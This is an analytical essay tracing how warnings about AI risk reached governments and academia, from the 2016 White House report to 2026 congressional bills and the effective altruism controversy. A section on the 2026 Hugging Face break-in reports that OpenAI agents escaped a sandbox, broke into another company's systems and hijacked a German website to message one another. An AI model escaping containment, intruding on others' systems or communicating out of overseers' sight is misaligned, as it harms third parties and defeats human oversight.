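Politicians are even less likely than AI researchers to have read the early essays. They learn about a technology mainly from advisers, company heads, lobbyists and the news, so for each official statement about AI risk, we can ask who brought the idea to the government.

### Washington in 2016

In May 2016 the White House announced a series of workshops on AI and asked the public for advice. In the report that followed in October, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, officials described a future in which people lose control of superintelligent machines and may die out. But they concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", according to the extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

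The officials did not dismiss the danger as imaginary. They argued that over the next few years the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were right: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and pay for some research on the longer term. The argument is reasonable if general AI is decades away, as they believed. It is weaker the sooner general AI is expected, because a government that expects superintelligence in three years might want to restrict it as well as study it.

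The officials linked the fear to science fiction and to recent remarks by "influential industry leaders". President Obama named one of these leaders that autumn when he told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about a superintelligent machine, but he thought later generations would be able to see it coming. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* two years earlier, so Obama had probably heard part of the argument from one of Bostrom's readers.

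The early writers' institutes also took part directly. Bostrom sent the White House four research topics, including how to keep a machine from resisting interruption. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that AI researchers should search for ways their systems might fail, as security experts do. The officials cited a MIRI paper and discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But AAAI, the AI scientists' society, told them that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The White House mostly followed the view of the AI profession.

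### Britain in 2021

Five years later the British government was more worried. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The term "non-aligned" comes from AI safety researchers. The government told its Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, and planned to work with defence experts and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes.

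The two governments differed less than these quotations suggest. Most of the British strategy is about skills, investment and regulation, and it puts the effects of existing systems first, as the Americans had. But it came out 14 months before ChatGPT, so it cannot have been a response to the excitement about chatbots, though it may have been a response to other progress. The British government was proud of London's DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program had solved a 50-year-old problem in biology the year before.

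A link in the strategy gives some direct evidence of where the officials got their confidence that the worry was respectable. They wrote that concern about non-aligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and on the same page they linked to a 2016 article in which Allan Dafoe and the well-known computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Oren Etzioni's survey. Dafoe later became Bostrom's colleague at FHI, where he led the work on AI governance.

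Lobbying may have helped too. In June 2021 Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) set out in *Future Proof* how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. They came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), from the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, and from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. According to FHI, Angus Mercer, a former government adviser who ran the think tank, said that ministers must put these risks "at the very heart" of their promised AI strategy. Some effective altruists credit *Future Proof* with the strategy's passage on general AI.

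The dates fit, but the government credited its AI Council, a group of independent experts, with a key role. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy to a 2017 report on growing the AI industry and to a roadmap that the council published earlier in 2021. These documents explain why Britain wanted a strategy, but not necessarily why the strategy included non-aligned general AI. When it came out, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of FHI and the Cambridge centre, praised its attention to long-term risks and offered to help. Their statement shows that they wanted influence, but not how much they had already had.

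### The pause letter, the *Time* essay and Bletchley Park

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no leading company paused. The letter's notes cite *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and a paper on the present-day harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who protested that the letter distracted people from those harms.

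Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* a week later, he wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a superhuman AI under present conditions. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking every advanced chip and willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a Fox News reporter read a line from the essay to the White House press secretary, and people in the briefing room laughed.

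The British government took the subject more seriously. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In October, a few days before his summit on AI safety, he said in a speech that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and in support he quoted that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, which hundreds of experts had signed. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He cited scientists and company heads as authorities and did not mention the early writers.

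One of Sunak's appointments does have a connection to LessWrong. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run a new government taskforce on AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had written an essay for the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI", in which he quoted Shane Legg's description of AI as the number one risk of the century, from his 2011 interview on LessWrong. But Hogarth introduced Legg as DeepMind's chief scientist, and the remark would have been much less persuasive coming from an anonymous member of the site.

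By that summer Mercer's think tank, CLTR, was also working with CETaS, a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Together they produced *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of trouble controlling systems that do not match human intent. They covered bias and privacy and did not mention extinction, so governments with different worries could sign. The guests included the Future of Life Institute, CLTR and Open Philanthropy, along with critics such as the AI Now Institute. MIRI was not on the published list.

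### Advisers and fellowships

Effective altruists also paid for some of the people who advised governments. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and government departments. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had once worked at FHI. Reporter.gr, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describes a small group of technology donors who spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants, fellowships and non-profits. Their money trained people for both AI companies and policy work.

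This is good evidence that effective altruists had access to officials. It is weaker evidence that they changed what officials did, because a congressional office that needs technical help may well accept an expert it doesn't have to pay. Others with an interest in AI policy also used fellowships. Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through an older scientific programme.

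Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026, governments had mostly been responding to warnings about machines that did not exist yet. On 21 July that year, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox (a closed testing environment) and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* puts the number of agents in the hundreds, while The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, puts it at more than 1,200.

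Within two days, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". On 28 July, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. In August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the break-in.

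Most of Congress still did very little. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that members were preoccupied with other matters and that the Senate was still in recess. That day Reuters revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board to communicate with one another.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues agreed in public. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and Republican leaders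 gave no sign of hurrying.

Alarmed lawmakers mostly pointed to who was giving the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher.

The career of Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who backed Coxon, helps separate the effect of the message from that of its setting. In 2022, when he worked at MIRI, Hubinger told an audience of AI safety fellows that a certain kind of AI would simply murder us once it believed it could, but few people noticed. In September 2026, as a team leader at Anthropic, he wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Tens of millions of people saw the post, and legislators repeated his concern.

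Hubinger's view had hardly changed in those four years, but AI agents had begun to break into companies' servers, and he now worked for one of the firms that build such agents. Those changes probably explain most of the new attention. But the early writers and their donors had also helped to put people in place who could explain the danger when politicians asked. Hubinger had come from Yudkowsky's institute, and Reporter.gr reports that the philanthropy with the largest role in AI safety gave more than $15 million in one year to the non-profit that runs the fellowship he had addressed.

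Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to argue for focusing on AI's more immediate harms. He also changed his mind because of the technology, concluding that serious danger was near once models could reason through problems and agents could use a computer. He still thinks warnings of human extinction go too far.

### A congressman and a book

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, may have become concerned more directly through Yudkowsky's work. The rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz says on his blog, thezvi, that reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, convinced Casar of the danger.

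The book restates Yudkowsky's old fear for the age of deep learning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow a modern AI instead of designing it, adjusting a huge network until its outputs score well without knowing what goals it acquires. These goals are likely to match the intended ones only roughly. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, but people then invented sweeteners with no energy. A superintelligence with goals of its own would want resources that people need to live, and would be able to take them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building such a machine, since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

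Critics of the book, including William MacAskill, object to the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI, look inside it and correct it before they build a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections which work on a weak system may fail on one clever enough to get round them.

Mowshowitz has long shared Yudkowsky's worries and would like the story about Casar to be true, so Casar himself would be a better source for it. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar did not mention the book. He described superintelligence as a weapon that could defy commands to turn itself off and cited a poll in which about 70% of Americans wanted to ban it. Two days later, in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argued that if Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sign statements comparing AI to nuclear weapons,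 a federal agency should oversee AI.

The timing slightly supports Mowshowitz's story. Casar and Sanders had announced by 4 September, before Coxon's post, that they planned to ban superintelligence, so Casar was not simply caught up in the excitement that followed it. He could still have been responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the two men unveiled on 23 September, is further evidence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes its definition of superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. In 2014 Bostrom defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". The wording is too close to be a coincidence, though Bostrom's definition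 is now so common that whoever drafted the bill may not have known where it came from. Casar also said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", Yudkowsky's usual name for the runaway process that Good described.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban's sponsors also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their proposal goes well beyond the assessment Britain planned in 2021.

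If Casar did change his mind because of the book, he is the clearest case of Yudkowsky persuading a legislator directly. But the book came out more than a decade after the early essays, from a commercial publisher, when AI was already in the news every day. Soares has noticed the difference this makes. He told *New York* magazine, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. But when he went to Washington that September to meet one representative, about six came in with questions such as how much time was left.

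The Future of Life Institute, part of the older network, also held a one-day assembly in Washington on 15 September. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers.

### How credit became an accusation

The Trump administration blamed the alarm on effective altruists. Senior officials began attacking them in the week after Coxon's post, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards reports that official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that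 he would encourage superintelligence, by which he seems to have meant AI in general. He wanted government documents to replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

The memo saying that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" was circulating in the White House that same week. Its author complained that the movement puts "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" describes Dario Amodei's ties of family and friendship to the movement. Curi and Caputo point out that the memo does not directly link Amodei to the positions it attacks on abortion, veganism or the rights of digital minds.

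Some of the ties are real. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. She told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was not a theme of the company. These answers are about how people describe themselves and do not change who funded whom. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, makes the more damaging objection that the memo should have targeted the rationalists instead.

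The Stanford Review, which Peter Thiel co-founded as a student, went further than the memo. It alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government slowdown and used the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to carry it out. The table separates the facts the Review gives from the conclusions it draws.

| What the newspaper found | What this supports | What remains unproven |
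|---|---|---|
| A fund led by Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute gave money to Encode AI, one of two non-profits that helped with the employees' letter | People with an old interest in AI risk helped to organise the letter | That 1,300 employees of rival companies signed for any reason but their own concern |
| Staff of METR and Redwood Research have past jobs, friends or partners in effective altruism | The investigators and the campaigners belong to the same social circle | That the investigators got the facts of the break-in wrong |
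| Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also introduced an AI bill, took donations from Anthropic | Anthropic wanted good relations with both | That the money affected either bill |
| The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and Encode's lawyer shared the post within 15 minutes | Coxon planned the publicity, and some people may have known in advance | That anyone else planned his resignation |

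Newspapers often agree to hold an interview until an announcement is made, so the 18 minutes are less suspicious than they look. The ties between METR, Redwood and their funders matter more. A lawmaker who hears the same warning from an investigator, a campaigner and a company employee may think they are three independent opinions, even though all three people have read the same books and two have the same donors.

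But people can organise a campaign about a danger they really believe in. The sequence of events also counts against the idea that the network controlled Congress. The network could point to the break-in by 21 July, the letter a week later and the investigation by late August, yet Irwin still found Congress quiet in September. The newspaper gives no evidence that anyone in the network made OpenAI's agents break into another company, and its writers admit that the proposed measures might well reduce the risk. Forlini reports that critics of the administration see its attack on effective altruism as a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

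Some left-wing critics are suspicious of the companies instead. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. A limit on every company would let both spend less without falling behind.

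Mowshowitz replies that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. This reply is convincing for Coxon, who gave up his shares, but less so for the chief executives, who kept theirs while both companies prepared to sell stock to the public.

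## How the origins slowed acceptance

Officials in the Trump administration tried to discredit warnings about AI by pointing to the movement behind them. Many academics had long kept their distance for a similar reason. In Celia Ford's Transformer essay on the field's insularity, David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

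These remarks show that academics thought little of the community, but they don't explain why. Academics may have distrusted a group of amateurs on the internet, or found the claim absurd and thought less of anyone who made it. In the second case, they would have thought no better of a group of professors who made the same claim.

Martin Rees's 2003 comment about the "visionary fringe" suggests that the claim itself was a large part of the problem. Rees was writing about Vinge, who taught mathematics at a university, and Kurzweil, a successful inventor. Burden and colleagues call Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable, because nobody yet had a formal theory or any observations to support such grand claims. By 2015 Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and he wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015) that concerns about AI were rising on the agenda, "and rightly".

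### What put academics off

The early writing was long and full of its own jargon. Yudkowsky's main series of posts, known as the Sequences, runs to hundreds of essays, many of which assume the reader knows the earlier ones. A professor who wanted a ten-page version of the argument had trouble finding one. The habit of answering questions with a reading list lasted. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the community asked for more peer-reviewed papers. One commenter disagreed, saying that universities are slow and that anyone who doubted this should read Yudkowsky's sequence on science.

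Few of the early writers submitted their work to journals or conferences. The New Yorker observed in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, its profile of Bostrom, that the argument had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, so both sides had come across as caricatures. Academics also find it hard to build on work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and students usually can't count a blog post towards a degree.

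The early writers could have done something about the slow acceptance of their work. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, and unfair reviewers were not among them. The researchers said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. These reasons date from long after the early period, but the early writers had even less experience of academic publishing.

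Many in the community also distrusted universities. According to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the community's early members thought academia was not ready to create a new field, so they relied on independent researchers and centres such as MIRI. Some commenters still agreed. One thought universities might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed a solution in ten. Another expected that a university with money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release. These worries are sensible, but they would not have made a professor who read them feel invited to help.

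The fear of AI also came with hopes that many academics found embarrassing. Until 2013 Yudkowsky's institute had "Singularity" in its name, a word the public associated with Kurzweil. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, which covered a singularity conference, explained the danger alongside Kurzweil's hope that AI would conquer death, and had the word "nerdocalypse" in its headline. Scholars of religion called such hopes "Apocalyptic AI". In Geraci and Robinson's account, believers feel trapped in slow, mortal bodies and expect to escape by uploading their minds into machines, a story that follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

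The early writers were only partly to blame for this association. The AI scientists' panel of 2008–09 complained about Kurzweil and films but did not mention Yudkowsky. Academic authors could not avoid the association either. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Max Tegmark's and Bostrom's books had "wonderful stories" that made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean the greatest risk lay there.

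Much of the early theory was about idealised agents, which give every possible outcome a value and a probability and choose the action with the best expected result. Burden and colleagues point out that AI research as a whole was moving the same way in the 2000s, so the choice was not unusual at the time. After 2012, however, the most successful systems were neural networks, which consist of huge lists of numbers with no explicitly written goal. Machine learning researchers who read MIRI papers found theorems about perfect reasoners and very little they could try out on a network.

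Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers thought its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people know little but are very confident. One claim that gave this impression was that AIs will be rational agents. Bostrom faced a similar objection even though he was an Oxford professor. In an article reposted by Transcend Media Service, a critic accused him of relying on assumptions about thought that AI's founders had held decades ago and that experience had since discredited.

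### The people who joined anyway

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey gives some idea of how often the community put people off. Rose classed ten of the 34 organisations, writings and meeting places on the list as rationalist or close to it. He found that respondents reported negative feelings about these ten more often than about the others, and more often said that they had reduced the good respondents could do. But negative ratings were rare for nearly everything, and some rationalist items did very well, including Yudkowsky's writing.

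The survey left out people who read LessWrong and gave up on it, so the site may have put off far more academics than these answers suggest. The survey also can't show whether people disliked the ideas, the tone or the other people on the site.

Ford argues that the community solved some of academia's problems but created others. It built training programmes, found donors and published on its own websites, which let it move quickly, but it gave up outside scrutiny and the trust that the public places in scientists. To join the AI Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. Researchers who study language told Ford that newcomers from the safety community tend to "rediscover" methods that already exist.

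Several readers objected in the comments at Transformer. One called most of the criticism a few years out of date and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. This reader wrote that training programmes recruited among rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT because most interested people were there, but that they now look elsewhere, and one advertises on LinkedIn. Another reader said that most fellows of MATS, a large training programme, publish at a main conference, and that the British government could support only half the projects it wanted to with a £15 million fund.

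These are good replies about the present. Saphra herself says safety is now a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. But the replies don't do much to defend the early writers, because the first reader concedes that recruitment used to stay within the circle.

The defence that peer review is too slow is also more convincing for recent years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In 2005 no company was releasing a new model every few months, so a three-month wait would have mattered very little.

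### Gebru and Torres's critique

Some scholars object to the community's origins on moral grounds. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR page introducing their 2024 paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal of AI research.

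Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One link is the British biologist Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". They say later groups kept the ambition to produce superior beings and came to see AGI as the way to do it. They argue that the pursuit of AGI has harmed marginalised people and concentrated power, while talk of "safety" has helped companies avoid blame.

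Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system that has a defined task, but an AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can say what a complete test would be. They want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead. Although the two sides disagree, this is close to Yudkowsky's view in 2008 that AI designers should understand their machines as well as engineers understand a bridge.

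Torres's charge that the movement neglects living people rests on longtermist arithmetic. If the future could hold a thousand trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth a billion lives on average, more than almost any charity could save today. Some people inside the community dislike this reasoning too. *The role of academia in AI Safety* describes feeling "Pascal mugged" on first hearing it, the community's term for being talked into something by a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

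The best-known reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. The TESCREAL label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths. Brennan adds that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to worry without counting people not yet born.

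Brennan is right about this, and we can't tell from an idea's origins whether people will be able to control a machine. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they say that the movement helped to make AGI a goal, because the early histories of DeepMind and OpenAI support that claim.

Their paper came out after Hinton, Bengio and several governments had taken up AI risk, so it did not cause the earlier delay, but it helps explain why some researchers who study present-day harms still avoid the field. *Studying People to Study AI* describes AI safety and AI ethics as two divided camps. It cites a study in which some members attack the other camp, some ignore it, some work alongside it without mixing, and some try to bring the two together. The ethics researchers already studied how AI goes wrong, so they might have been natural allies of the safety researchers.

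### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

The complaint that AI risk distracts from present harms is older than the TESCREAL paper. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 article in *Nature*. In June 2023 the journal's editors made the same complaint and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

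In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied to the editors that people can care about both kinds of risk, though he admitted that time and money are limited. He also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he thought a technology that might end the species should be at least that safe. He warned that disrespecting a messenger because you dislike the message is a "danger sign". Price co-founded the Cambridge centre, so he was defending his own field.

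*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Critics who say, for example, that talk of extinction produces hype and investment need to show that it does, and that the hype then draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. This explanation fits 2023 well but is weaker for 2015, when a belief in the power of superintelligence was one of the reasons for starting OpenAI.

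Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read items about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content differed. Participants then rated various risks. The table shows how much higher or lower people who had read about extinction rated present harms than the control group did.

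| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings were a distraction, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects. After they corrected for this, the only clear result in the table was the first, that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms.

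This is strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide them between problems that a reader can worry about at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

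### Whether the work could have started elsewhere

Bostrom opened FHI at Oxford in 2005, with financial support from James Martin, as The New Yorker reports. In 2008 the University of Lugano in Switzerland gave Shane Legg a doctorate for a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Taken literally, then, it is false that no university would have hosted the early writers' work in 2005, though some defend them on that ground, arguing that the alternative to a fringe origin was no work at all.

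Bostrom had a doctorate, a donor and an institute that studied many other dangers, and Legg's thesis was mostly about how to define and measure intelligence. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had never been to college, and no department was likely to hire him to work on Friendly AI. In 2005, publishing online was probably the only realistic option for him and for most of the people around him.

The defence is weaker for the years that followed. By 2010 Chalmers, an eminent philosopher, was ready to discuss the subject in a journal, and nothing prevented MIRI from writing more for academic readers. In 2012, when the institute was 12 years old, Karnofsky complained that it had no impressive endorsements. But more papers would have meant fewer essays, and it was the essays that persuaded Tallinn. Their informal style put off professors but attracted people who would never have read a philosophy journal.

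### Telling the messengers from the message

An experiment could measure how much an argument's source affects whether AI scientists take it seriously. Researchers would give them all the same one-page argument about losing control of machines, telling half that a Berkeley professor wrote it and the other half that it came from LessWrong. If, for example, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second took it seriously, the stated source would account for the 20-point gap.

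The reading test in Field's survey is the closest anyone has come so far to testing whether the origins of AI risk arguments slowed their acceptance, but it can't answer that question. Participants read Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *Wired* reporter. Because the argument changed with the author, the test can't separate their effects, and none of the texts came from the early LessWrong writers. Even a better experiment would measure attitudes today, when the claim that AI poses a risk is much less strange than it was in 2008.

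For the earlier period we have to compare similar claims from different people. Good was a respected statistician when he described the intelligence explosion in 1965, but academics mostly ignored the idea for decades. There was no internet community like LessWrong to embarrass them, so other causes were evidently enough to keep them from accepting it. Part of the difficulty may be psychological. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They work for advocacy and campaign groups and were studying how to mobilise the public, so their explanation may not hold for academics.

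The reception of *Superintelligence* suggests that the origins of AI risk arguments did slow their acceptance. Karnofsky thought the book's message was very similar to MIRI's, yet it won praise from people who had ignored MIRI for years. Bostrom's position at Oxford must have helped, but so did his clearer writing and the rise of deep learning, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

On this evidence, the strangeness of the claim probably caused most of the delay, and the community's habits made it worse, especially between about 2009 and 2014, when some academics were willing to listen. Referees' reports and grant rejections from those years would be better evidence. They would show whether reviewers objected mainly to the claim, dismissing Bostrom's papers as science fiction as readily as MIRI's, or mainly to blogs and missing credentials. Journals and funders keep such documents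 private and have probably thrown many away.

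## What would have happened without the early writing

Sceptics think AI risk would have become an academic subject even without the early writers, because AI got better. If progress in AI were the only cause, each rise in acceptance should have followed a jump in what machines could do, whereas some rises should have come before those jumps if the writing mattered too.

### Progress in AI

The run of advances began in 2012 with the image-recognition network that Geoffrey Hinton built with two students. The next year DeepMind presented a program that learnt to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Its AlphaGo program won at Go in March 2016. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. As Burden and colleagues explain, earlier language models usually did only the job their makers had trained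 them for, such as translation. GPT-3 would attempt a new job that a user described in a few sentences, such as adding numbers, summarising an article or writing a poem. OpenAI released a similar model to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 and 2026 companies were selling agents that could work on a task for hours without help.

Much of this progress came from more computing power. Burden and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015. Over five years, computation grows less than 6-fold at the first rate and about 1,500-fold at the second.

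The table sets these advances beside some of the main signs of acceptance.

| Period | Progress in AI | Acceptance of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | No jump on the scale of the later ones | FHI opens; the standard textbook covers the risk; Chalmers publishes his article |
| 2012–2015 | Image recognition; Atari | The Cambridge centre opens; *Superintelligence* appears; scientists meet in Puerto Rico |
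| 2016–2021 | AlphaGo; GPT-3 | Russell's Berkeley centre opens; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears; Britain mentions the risk in its AI strategy |
| 2022–2024 | ChatGPT and its successors | Hinton and Bengio speak out; governments meet at Bletchley Park |
| 2025–2026 | Agents | Members of Congress propose bans and kill switches |

The first row counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' case, because an Oxford institute, a textbook and a philosophy journal took up the subject while AI scientists were still calling their field's progress disappointing. But only a few dozen people were involved, and most of their colleagues took no notice.

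The years from 2012 to 2021 are harder to interpret. Russell opened his centre five months after AlphaGo's victory, but he had been raising the problem with colleagues since 2013, so the victory cannot have been his reason. It may have helped him recruit students. From late 2022 the order of events supports the sceptics' view, because the most famous scientists and most governments acted within a year of ChatGPT's release.

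### Papers, people and press

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers in November 2023. They combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and found 2,666 papers, then found another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. They read these papers and kept 383. The number of such papers per year has grown since 2016, well before ChatGPT was released.

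Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that deep learning was part of the reason the number of safety papers grew. It may have been nearly the whole reason, since papers on every kind of machine learning multiplied in those years, and one can't tell from a count of safety papers alone whether their share of the total rose.

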